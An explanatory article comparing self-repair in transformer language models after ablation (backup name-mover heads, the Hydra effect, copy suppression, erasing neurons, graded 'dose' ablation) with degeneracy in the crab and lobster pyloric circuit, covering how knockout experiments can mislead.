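# Self-repair in transformers and degeneracy in biological circuits

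## The two systems and the terms used to compare them

Self-repair occurs when a researcher removes one part of a transformer language model and later parts make up for some of the loss. In biology, degeneracy means that different structures carry out the same function. A standard example in neuroscience is a small circuit in crabs and lobsters. The properties of its cells and synapses can differ considerably from animal to animal, while the rhythm they produce stays much the same. Both self-repair and degeneracy complicate knockout experiments.

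### The logic of the knockout

In a knockout, researchers remove or silence part of a system to see what fails. Language model researchers call this ablation, while physiologists speak of lesioning a tissue or silencing a cell. If a function fails, the part was needed for it, and if little changes, the part presumably has little to do with that function. The size of any change between these extremes is a rough measure of how much the part matters.

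Much of what researchers believe about both systems rests on this reasoning. *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* recounts how physiologists worked out the wiring of the lobster circuit by recording from inside its cells and deleting cells. In language models, researchers look for a "circuit", a set of internal parts that together cause some behavior. The most direct way to find one is to ablate parts one at a time and measure how the output changes.

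An experimenter can conclude that a part does nothing from seeing no change when it is removed only if everything else keeps working as before. If another part takes over, or a part that was suppressing the output stops doing so, the experimenter sees a small change and underestimates the removed part. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes this ambiguity. When a component contributes a lot to the answer but removing it barely changes the answer, the ablation alone doesn't show whether the component is irrelevant or important but compensated for.

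Ablating one part at a time also underestimates the parts that compensate for the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the parts that normally supply the name activates backup heads. Single ablations underrate the primary parts because the backups compensate for their removal, and underrate the backups because they contribute little while the primary parts are intact. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant part on its activity, on the output's sensitivity to it and on the effect of ablating it alone. The two behave differently only after the primary parts are removed.

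### Decoder-only transformers

A decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and many later language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. One run from input to scores is called a forward pass. The weights, which are the numbers learned during training, stay fixed during a forward pass.

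Most of the work on self-repair builds on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head reads information at one token's position and writes it at another's, so the model can carry "Mary" from the start of a sentence to the place where it uses the name. An MLP layer processes each position separately, using thousands of simple units called neurons.

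None of these parts hands its output directly to the next. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and every later layer reads from that total. Rushing and Nanda use "component" for anything that adds to the stream, whether a whole layer, a single head or a single neuron. At a given position the final stream is just a sum:

r = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

where each C is the output of one component and the original token vector counts as one of them. Whatever a component writes stays in the stream unless a later one writes something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do exactly this kind of clearing.

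At the end the model normalizes the stream, which in essence means dividing it by a number proportional to its overall size, and multiplies the result by a matrix that yields one logit per vocabulary token. A logit is a token's score before the scores become probabilities. If one holds the divisor fixed, everything after the sum is linear, so the logit of the correct next token also splits into a sum:

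logit = w·C₁ + w·C₂ + … + w·Cₙ + b

Here w is the direction in the stream that raises that token's score, and b is a constant. A component's direct effect is its term w·C, the amount its own output adds to the logit with everything after it held fixed. A component can also affect the logit indirectly, by supplying something that later components use. Ablating the component and letting everything downstream respond gives its total effect.

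If nothing downstream depended on the component, the two numbers would agree. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between them:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

In one worked example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. Ablating the head removes this effect, a change of −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, meaning the rest of the network restored 0.3 of the missing 0.5 within the same forward pass.

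Holding the divisor fixed simplifies the accounting. In a real run, removing a component changes the size of the residual stream and therefore the divisor. This rescales the contribution of every other component, including those that never read the missing output.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

An experimenter can remove a cell from a ganglion and leave nothing in its place, but has to replace a transformer component's output with something else because, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, that output has no null value. Three replacements are common.

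Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for instance, averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different input.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. If a head's output stays near some large constant vector, later layers depend on that constant, and zeroing the head removes it along with any information about the particular sentence. Mean and resample ablation remove less. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they delete the information that varies across the chosen inputs and keep what is constant. If the prompts are all about who gave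 what to whom, these methods remove the name but leave general grammar processing intact.

Any of the three kinds of ablation can put the model into an internal state that no real text would produce, and Rushing and Nanda warn that its behavior there may be erratic. Some of the damage after an ablation may therefore come from the strange replacement and not from the absence of the original, which can lead to the opposite error from the one above. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the size of the residual stream most.

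How much the choice of replacement matters depends on the experiment. When *Through the Looking Glass* removed the components that its method had identified as necessary for a prediction, the results for the three replacements differed by at most seven percentage points. In the reverse test, which replaced everything except those components, the model still made the same prediction in 33 percent of cases under zero ablation and in 3 percent under resampling. The higher figure is misleading because zeroing the rest of the model also removes components that lower the predicted token's logit, which can raise that logit above its value in the intact model.

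Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all three on a single scale. Their models judge statements true or false, and each statement has a partner with the opposite verdict. A component is at +1 when it has its normal value, at −1 when it has the value it would take on the partner statement, and at 0 when it is midway between the two, with no true-or-false signal left. Zero and mean ablation fall at points that depend on the data and vary from prompt to prompt. Two experiments that both "ablate" a component may therefore have removed different amounts of its signal, and that alone could produce an apparent difference in self-repair. The scale requires a matched partner for every input, which ordinary text doesn't have.

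### The pyloric circuit

The stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of nerve cells that controls stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. In the crab, it has 26 neurons, about a third of which form the core of the pyloric circuit. *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* describes the crab's pyloric rhythm as constantly active, with a period of about one second. The average period was about 1.5 seconds in recordings from 99 lobsters that Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) used for *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*.

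The circuit has a pacemaker and two kinds of follower. The pacemaker is a single anterior burster (AB) neuron, electrically connected to two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons so that all three fire together. The followers are one lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and several pyloric (PY) neurons (five to eight in the lobster). The PD, LP and PY cells are also motor neurons, so the cells that generate the pattern are largely the same ones that drive the stomach muscles (*Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal*).

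All the chemical synapses in the circuit are inhibitory. AB bursts because of its own membrane properties, and the PD cells burst with it. While these cells fire, they keep LP and PY silent. When the burst ends, LP and PY fire on the rebound from inhibition. LP fires first, about 0.8 seconds after the start of the PD burst in the average lobster, and PY follows at about 1.14 seconds. Then the pacemaker fires again, which produces a repeating three-phase pattern of PD, LP, PY. LP also provides feedback by inhibiting the PD cells, and LP and at least some of the PY cells inhibit each other.

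A collection of conductances sets the timing. A conductance, measured in siemens, is how readily a type of ion channel or a synapse passes current. In the simplified circuit that Prinz and colleagues simulated, a synapse of 0 nanosiemens has no effect, while one of 100 nanosiemens holds the receiving cell's voltage nearly fixed for as long as the input lasts. The AB synapses act fast and the PD synapses slowly, so their relative strengths can change the order of events. For example, a model circuit in which LP gets mostly slow inhibition and PY mostly fast inhibition can fire in the order PD, PY, LP. The channels in each cell's own membrane also affect the timing. One model LP neuron ended its rebound burst by itself, while another kept firing until the next wave of inhibition arrived.

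Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of the circuit and found that widely different sets of conductances gave nearly indistinguishable rhythms. Their result suggests that an animal does not need each conductance to be close to one correct value.

### Redundancy and degeneracy

Biologists describe results like this with terms from Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally's 2001 paper on degeneracy in biological systems. A system is redundant when duplicate, interchangeable parts perform the same function, and degenerate when structurally different parts do, though those parts may differ in what else they do.

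The usual example of degeneracy is the genetic code. Cells read genes in three-letter units called codons, and most amino acids have more than one codon. UUA and CUA both stand for leucine, so a cell makes the same protein whichever one the gene contains. But the same mutation can affect the two codons differently. If the middle letter changes from U to A, UUA becomes UAA, which stops the cell from building the rest of the protein, whereas CUA becomes CAA, which only replaces leucine with another amino acid, glutamine.

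Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, base their whole account on that last feature. A disturbance that disables one exact duplicate disables all of them, but some degenerate parts can survive a disturbance that disables others. They argue that observing a system in a single context therefore can't distinguish duplicates from degenerate parts, and that counting solutions shows only how many there are. By this standard, the 2004 simulations left open whether their many circuits differed in any way that matters to the animal.

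Whether a system counts as degenerate also depends on which output the investigator considers and at what level the system is described, because the definition specifies neither. Two settings of a spinal circuit that bend the elbow by nearly the same angle are equivalent if the output is the bend, but may not be if the output is the timing of the motor neurons' firing. The level of description matters in an example that Paclet and Duprat take from a recent review. If any of four inputs can make a neuron fire by itself, the inputs are redundant. If they are weaker and of unequal strength, so that only certain combinations make the neuron fire, those combinations are degenerate. The input cells are the same in both cases and only the synapses differ, so the label depends on whether synaptic strength counts as part of the structure. A similar choice arises with a language model, where two heads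 might have interchangeable effects on the logit of one name but quite different effects on every other token.

Usage has drifted, perhaps unsurprisingly given this much latitude. Prinz and colleagues, working in Eve Marder's laboratory, wrote of "disparate" parameters in 2004. By 2021, according to Paclet and Duprat, the laboratory was calling such results degeneracy, with explicit reference to Edelman. *The Brain's Best Kept Secret Is Its Degenerate Structure* (Albantakis, Bernard and colleagues, 2024), a review that Marder co-wrote, defines degeneracy as multiple sets of solutions that can produce very similar performance. This is broader than the 2001 sense because the solutions don't have to differ in anything else. *Neural circuit function redundancy in brain disorders* (Mizusaki and O'Donnell, 2021) cites the same pyloric work as the main evidence for redundancy. The disagreement is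 only over the word, since it describes the same facts, including that animals with similar rhythms can differ in their sensitivity to temperature or acidity.

Machine learning adds a further sense. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) calls neural networks degenerate because many different choices of weights implement the same function. Part of this is plain algebra. An attention head's output depends on two weight matrices only through their product, W_O W_V. Multiply W_V by any invertible matrix M and W_O by its inverse, and the product is unchanged:

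(W_O M⁻¹)(M W_V) = W_O W_V

The weights are different, but the head does exactly what it did before on every possible input, so this case is nearer to redundancy in the biologists' sense than to degeneracy. In trained networks, different weights can also give only a similar function or, as *The Loss Kernel* (2025) notes, the same loss (the error score that training reduces). Those versions could well behave differently on unfamiliar input.

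Both senses now appear in work on artificial networks, occasionally in the same paper. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses the biological term to describe separately trained networks that solve the same task with different internal structures. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, apply it to different circuits that a search procedure finds within a single model, and cite the many-weights sense a few lines earlier. Below, "degeneracy" has the biological meaning unless otherwise noted.

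### Three questions

Much of the confusion comes from running together questions that need separate evidence:

1. Does one intact system hold several routes to an output?
2. Do different individuals reach the same output with different parameters?
3. How does a system respond to damage?

Differences between individuals don't determine whether each one has backups for its parts. A hundred animals could produce the same rhythm with a hundred different sets of conductances, even if each animal depended on a single irreplaceable cell. Conversely, a hundred identical machines could each carry a spare for every part.

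The classic pyloric finding is about differences between individuals. Prinz and colleagues compared working circuits with one another, without damaging any of them. They made a separate prediction about damage, that some mutations would have little visible effect because other conductances would shift to compensate.

Self-repair describes how a model responds to damage, and it may also indicate whether the intact model has several routes to the same answer. It involves no variation between individuals, since every copy of a trained model has the same weights. Recovery does not prove that a second route existed. Ahmad and colleagues describe components they call counterweights, which oppose an upstream signal in the intact model and oppose it less when that signal is removed. Removing the signal therefore reduces performance less than its direct effect would suggest, even if nothing else in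 the model can produce the answer.

*Brain's Best Kept Secret* (Bernard, 2023) presents a thought experiment about individual differences and damage. Bernard proposes that a measurement follows a separate rule, y = fᵢ(x), for each individual i. Neuroscientists tend to assume one rule, y = f(x), for every animal, so they average across animals. Suppose an experimenter blocks one type of potassium channel in several animals to learn what it does for a rhythm. The rhythm may weaken in some of them and continue unchanged in another, whose circuit had hardly used that channel. The average would then describe a role that the channel might not have in any of the animals.

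Responses to damage also differ in how long they take. Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, with every weight unchanged. An animal, unlike a transformer in use, can alter its parameters after the damage. Prinz and colleagues cite evidence that when a genetic manipulation changes the expression of one channel, the density of others may shift to compensate.

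## What happens when parts of a language model are removed

Researchers discovered self-repair by accident in one small model in 2022. By 2023 they had measured it in a much larger model, and by 2024 they had found it in several model families processing ordinary text. Papers from 2026 have repeated parts of these experiments, and one suggests that larger models repair less, at least on one task.

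### Name movers and their backups

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. In this task, called indirect object identification, the answer is the name that occurs only once. They built their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3 percent of the time.

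To find the heads that write the answer, Wang and colleagues took one head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names, put it into the original run, and let the change reach the logits without passing through any other head. Three heads stood out, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 by layer and position. They put an average of 59 percent of their attention on the correct name, and they copy whatever name they attend to, so the paper calls them name-mover heads. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to. The full circuit has 26 heads, including some that detect the repeated "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to it.

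Most types of head in the circuit came in several copies. To check that they had not missed any copies, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. They used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 5 percent, whereas it should have collapsed if the three heads had been the model's only source for "Mary".

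They then repeated their search in the damaged model and found that other heads were now writing the name. They kept the eight with an effect above 2 percent and no other known role, and called them backup name-mover heads. These heads had contributed little before the knockout. Only four closely resemble the name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and the remaining two attend mainly to "John". Exact spares would be more alike, so the group is closer to degeneracy than to redundancy, although the 2 percent cutoff was arbitrary.

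The score also held up because the two heads that normally lower the correct name's logit did so less after the knockout, and one of them, 10.7, began to raise it slightly. The 5 percent is therefore a net figure that doesn't show how much of the recovery came from the backups taking over.

Gong and colleagues repeated the knockout in 2026 and measured the backups' contribution separately. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or about 11 percent. The starting value is well below 3.56, so this percentage isn't strictly comparable with the original 5 percent. The eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. The increase was larger when the experimenters removed more of the name movers, while randomly chosen heads hardly changed.

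To test whether the backups' rising contribution helped preserve the answer, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than it had when the backups could respond, which is good evidence that their response causes part of the recovery. This extra drop is only about half of the 1.11 logits that the backups had gained, so other components presumably made up some of the loss caused by holding the backups fixed.

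The label "backup" describes what these heads do on one kind of sentence, but in more varied text, Rushing and Nanda saw some of them moving names while the model was intact.

### The Hydra effect

The earlier result came from one small model and a handful of templates, so it could have been a special case. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) looked for the same behavior in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation and stops before the answer. One, for example, names Honus Wagner and ends with "professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball".

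In "The Hydra Effect", McGrath et al. removed either all the attention heads in a layer or its MLP. They used resample ablation, which replaces the removed part's output with its output on another prompt. They averaged the effects over 15 other prompts because individual replacements had very different effects. For every layer, they measured the direct and total effects on the logit of the intact model's most likely token.

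McGrath and colleagues found that in most layers, the direct effect of ablation was larger than the total effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes what it writes to the logit and may also break later layers that rely on it. Except in the late layers, neither effect predicted the other well.

To find out why removing a layer did less damage than expected, they compared each later layer's direct effect before and after the ablation. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, though they admit the comparison is loose because later layers usually make up for only part of the loss.

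To measure the compensation across the whole dataset, they added up the changes in all the later layers:

compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

They then compared this sum with the direct effect of the ablated layer, prompt by prompt. Early layers had almost no direct effect, but removing them did a lot of damage through the layers that depend on them. The last layers had few layers after them that could respond. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At layer 23, compensation explained 92 percent of the variance in downstream changes.

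The 70 percent is the share of the loss that the model recovered, while the 92 percent describes how regular the response was from prompt to prompt. A perfectly regular response could still restore only a tenth of the loss. In this model, the fitted response was smaller than the loss for every ablated attention layer after layer 13, so removing one of these layers still did net damage.

The name "Hydra" also fits some layers better than others. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, a later attention layer often provided much of the compensation. When they ablated layer 23, where the response was most regular, nearly all the compensation came from MLP layers that had been lowering the top token's logit and now lowered it less, rather than from a layer that took over the ablated layer's role.

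Opposition of this kind also occurs in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tends to partly cancel the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of neighboring layers was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means pointing in exactly opposite directions. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer's correction changed to match.

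Some of the compensation after a whole-layer ablation may therefore come from counterweights, which is how Ahmad and colleagues explain self-repair in general. But counterweights can't fully explain self-repair after the name movers are removed, because GPT-2 is one of the two families in which Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern, and its backup heads do write the missing name.

### Single heads on ordinary text

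Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time instead of a whole layer, and used ordinary text, which is more varied than factual prompts. Their main example was Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, which they tested on a million tokens from The Pile, its training dataset. They also tested other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, using smaller samples for some.

For each token, they recorded the head's direct effect on the logit of the word that actually came next. They then resample-ablated the head and recorded the new logit. The head in the earlier example, with a direct effect of 0.5, showed partial repair, but the same head could have produced quite different results:

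| Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No repair |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overshoot: the model predicts the word better without the head |
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Breakage: later components do worse without the head |

Rushing and Nanda treat breakage as a separate phenomenon. They also shift the logits so that their average over the vocabulary is zero. Otherwise, adding the same amount to every token's logit would count as repair, even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

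In every model family tested, the model partly made up for the removal of many of the heads in its later layers, on average. This was true even of heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no attention or MLP layer after them, so only the final normalization can respond to their removal.

A single head has a sizable direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda compared models by averaging over the 2 percent of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. These averages show what happens when a head is most useful, and they are weak evidence about a typical token.

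The effect of removing a head also varies widely from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads showed repair on average, but the amount differed greatly between tokens. Another often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect barely predicted how the logit changed when the head was removed. On some tokens, removing a head improved the prediction. McGrath and colleagues had already found a poor match between direct and total effects for whole layers. Rushing and Nanda had hoped that smaller ablations would give cleaner results, but they did not.

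Some of this scatter may come from the replacements rather than the model. McGrath and colleagues found that a single resampled output could have a very different effect from the average of 15. That probably can't explain all of the scatter, but it is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from any one token.

Even a typical percentage is hard to state. If a head's direct effect on a token is close to zero, dividing the repair by it gives a huge number, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. When Rushing and Nanda calculated percentages, they left out most tokens and clipped the rest to between 0 and 100. The 70 percent from the Chinchilla experiment is an average for whole layers on factual prompts, so it would be a poor estimate for one head on one token.

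### Heads that seem to go without repair

The measure covers only what a component adds directly to the output logits, which Rushing and Nanda describe as a strong limitation of their work. It misses what many heads do. In the Mary and John task, the heads that detect the repeated name write their results at the second "John", several words before the model answers. A head can directly affect a prediction only from the position where the model makes it, so these heads have no direct effect on the choice between "Mary" and "John".

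For a head like that, the formula gives zero self-repair whether the head is useless or the model replaces it perfectly, because either way the direct effect is zero and the logit doesn't change. Finding this kind of repair would require a different measurement, such as whether the information about the repeated name still reaches the name movers.

Rushing and Nanda also report anecdotally that two types of head don't seem to be repaired. Previous-token heads copy information about each token to the position after it. Induction heads use that information to continue repeated text. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier, an induction head raises the logit of "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. Rushing and Nanda suggest that these functions may be too basic for the model to spread over interchangeable heads.

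Later evidence is mixed. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports mean-ablating the five strongest induction heads in each of several models and testing the models on repeated blocks of random tokens. This removed only 4.7 percent of the gain from repetition in GPT-2 medium and 3.6 percent in GPT-2 large, which the paper describes as extreme cases of compensation. In four other models, ablating the five heads alone had a larger effect.

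Compensation is only one possible explanation for the small losses in performance. A large model may have dozens of induction heads working at the same time, in which case removing five would reduce performance only slightly even if none of the others responded. Only comparing the drop in performance with the five heads' direct effect could show whether the remaining heads did more than before.

Gong and colleagues tested for a response more directly. After removing a set of heads, they held each remaining head at the output it had in the intact model and measured how much worse the model did. Any further loss in performance was repair that the head had been supplying. Their method for finding backups did better than chance at predicting which heads these would be in 11 of 12 tests, including tests on induction heads. But the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so the method was a weak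 guide to which heads do the repair outside the original name-mover circuit.

Removing some heads clearly damages a model's abilities. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by about 41 percent under zero ablation and 36 percent under mean ablation, so the result doesn't depend much on what replaces the heads' outputs. Removing five random heads lowered performance by about 6 percent, with a large spread between trials. Removing the five mathematics heads lowered performance on general language tasks by only about 1 percent. The experiment didn't record direct effects, so there may have been some repair, but far too little to preserve the skill.

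### Repair in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found that self-repair on the Mary and John task became weaker as models grew. If it had become stronger, knockouts would be less informative in larger models. They compared six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order, so size is the main difference between them.

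Gupta and colleagues removed the heads that retrieve the correct name, starting with the strongest, until each model had lost a direct effect of roughly 0.8 logits. If removing a whole head would have exceeded that target, they weakened it instead. They did not remove the same number of heads from each model because heads contribute different amounts, which would have made the test unfair. They then tested the damaged models on 2,000 new prompts. In the table, a negative fall means that the model favored the correct name more strongly after the damage than before.

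| Parameters | Direct effect removed (logits) | Fall in logit difference | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models more than made up for the loss, while the two largest restored about a third of it. The pattern was similar in a separate comparison with a smaller loss, where the heads lost 0.5 logits of direct effect. The smallest model restored about 0.55 logits and the largest about 0.12.

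Gupta and colleagues used zero ablation, which changes the size of the residual stream. This change explains little of the difference in repair between the smallest and largest models. It contributed 0.12 logits of repair in the smallest model and 0.05 in the largest, while total repair differed by almost 0.6 logits.

Heads in the large models still respond to the damage. In the 12-billion-parameter model, Gupta and colleagues picked out the 34 heads that accounted for most of the helpful response and held their outputs at the values they had before the damage. The fall in the logit difference grew from 0.58 to 0.88. Yet the changes in all the surviving heads, apart from those that suppress the answer, added up to a net gain of only 0.07 logits. This may be because many heads respond and partly cancel each other out, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

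The trend also appeared with milder damage. Companies often compress a model by quantization, storing its weights with less precision to make it cheaper to run. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of the name-retrieving heads to 4 bits, which left the heads working but less accurate. In the smallest Pythia model, 55 percent of the lost direct effect showed up in the output, compared with 91 percent in the largest. In OPT, another family of models, the share rose from 41 percent at 125 million parameters to 98 percent at 6.7 billion.

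These results come from one templated task and only one trained model of each size, so the sharp drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters could partly reflect how those particular models turned out. In the Chinchilla experiment, a model of about 7 billion parameters restored about 70 percent of the loss, while the Pythia model of almost the same size restored 32 percent, so size alone can't explain the difference. The experiments differed in nearly every other way. The Chinchilla experiment removed whole layers and used prompts that called for facts, while the Pythia experiment removed selected heads and used prompts that called for names. They also replaced the removed parts differently and used different scores.

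## How the compensation works inside the model

When a component is lost, a later one can compensate by taking over its job or by no longer cancelling its output. The usual measure counts both as self-repair, although only the first gives the model a second way to reach the answer. Researchers have found examples of both, and have traced another part of the repair to the arithmetic at the model's output.

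### Erasure and replacement

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model. An early component copies an input u, so its output is x = u while the model is intact. A later component adds a response f, and the final output is the sum:

y = x + f(x, u)

An experimenter ablates the early component by setting x to 0. Two choices of f leave y exactly as it was. In erasure, f = −x, so the later component cancels whatever the early one writes and the output is always 0. In replacement, f is 0 as long as x = u and becomes u otherwise, so the output is always u. With u = 1, the numbers are:

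| | Later component, intact | Later component, after ablation | Output, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In both rows, the early component loses a direct effect of 1 and the later component's contribution rises by 1, so the output stays the same and the formula for self-repair gives 1. To tell the two rows apart, an experimenter has to know what the later component was doing before the ablation.

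Real components usually cancel only part of a signal. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response. Ablating the early component lowers the logit by only 0.3x, so the measured self-repair is 0.7x, even though no component has added new support for the answer.

Replacement can also be gradual. Like the switch, the rule f = u − x gives 0 in the intact model and u after a full ablation, so removing a component completely can't show which rule a model follows. The two rules differ only for partial damage. If u = 1 and the experimenter halves x to 0.5, the switch adds 1 and the output overshoots to 1.5, whereas the gradual rule adds 0.5 and the output stays at 1.

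### Copy suppression

The best understood case of erasure is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that lower the correct name's logit in the Mary and John task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that it does much the same thing in ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love", which has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

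The head's weights fit this description. For about 85 percent of GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. To measure how much of the head's effect comes from copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. On web text, the head kept about 77 percent of its effect on the model's predictions.

Copy suppression produces self-repair because the head responds to a prediction that other components have made. When an experimenter removes the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so the head suppresses it less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much this ablation changed each later head's contribution, then divided each change by the sum of all the changes. Head 10.7 and the other suppressor, 11.10, accounted for 39 percent of the repair. That figure is a share of the net change, since some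 heads changed in the opposite direction, and it comes from a single task.

The backup heads work the other way around:

| Type of head | When the name movers predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | Attends to "Mary" more | Lowers its logit |
| Backup | Attends to "Mary" less | Raises its logit |

Removing the name movers reverses both shifts in attention, and both reversals favor "Mary". The backups are therefore closer to replacements, but the name movers already influence them in the intact model by turning the backups' attention away from the name.

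It is less clear what the backups respond to. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", so that the later heads didn't receive it. Most backups behaved much as before, so something else in that output must affect them.

In the Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues blocked the output of the name-retrieving heads from reaching selected later heads, while every other component still received it. The suppressor heads suppressed less, as one would expect if they read that output directly. The backup heads barely changed, or shifted slightly away from compensating, although they had responded when the retrieving heads were removed entirely. Their response apparently depends on changes elsewhere in the model.

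Suppressor heads can also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 lowers a token's logit, head 11.10 has less to suppress, so ablating 10.7 often makes 11.10 suppress more. Self-repair can therefore preserve a component's negative effect as well as a positive one.

### Neurons that stop erasing

In the Chinchilla experiment, much of the compensation came from late MLP layers that had been lowering the top token's logit. To find neurons responsible for self-repair, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and chose the tokens on which that layer repaired the most. For each token, they picked the neuron whose contribution had risen the most.

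Most of these neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit and now lowered it less. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit even in the intact model, so measuring only the layer's total effect would have hidden this erasure.

A few neurons often account for a large share of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer, restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect for more than 40 percent of the tokens they examined. But the largest increase among thousands of neurons will always look like repair. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40 percent of the neurons in the layer change slightly and that these changes mostly cancel out, so the top few can add up to more than the layer's net repair.

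The neurons that do the repair also vary with the text. No single neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of the tokens that the last layer of Pythia-160M repaired most. A researcher who found the erasing neurons for one prompt would probably have to search again for the next.

### Varying the dose

An ordinary ablation compares only two states, with and without the component. Ahmad and colleagues tested several states in between, using models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged the matched true and false statements described earlier, and the score was the logit of the right verdict minus the logit of the wrong one.

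In each model they found one or two "core" neurons that carried much of the verdict. Giving these neurons the values they had on the partner statement removed 53 to 57 percent of the margin. The researchers then set the core to various points on the scale described earlier, from +1 (its normal value) through 0 (midway) to −1 (its value on the partner). If a core neuron has the value a on the statement and a′ on its partner, then setting it to v gives a dose of:

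λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to 3 gives a dose of 0, which removes the true-or-false signal. Setting it to 0, as in zero ablation, gives a dose of −1.5, which is more strongly "false" than the false statement's dose of −1. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements gives a dose near +1 or −1, with the sign decided more or less by chance.

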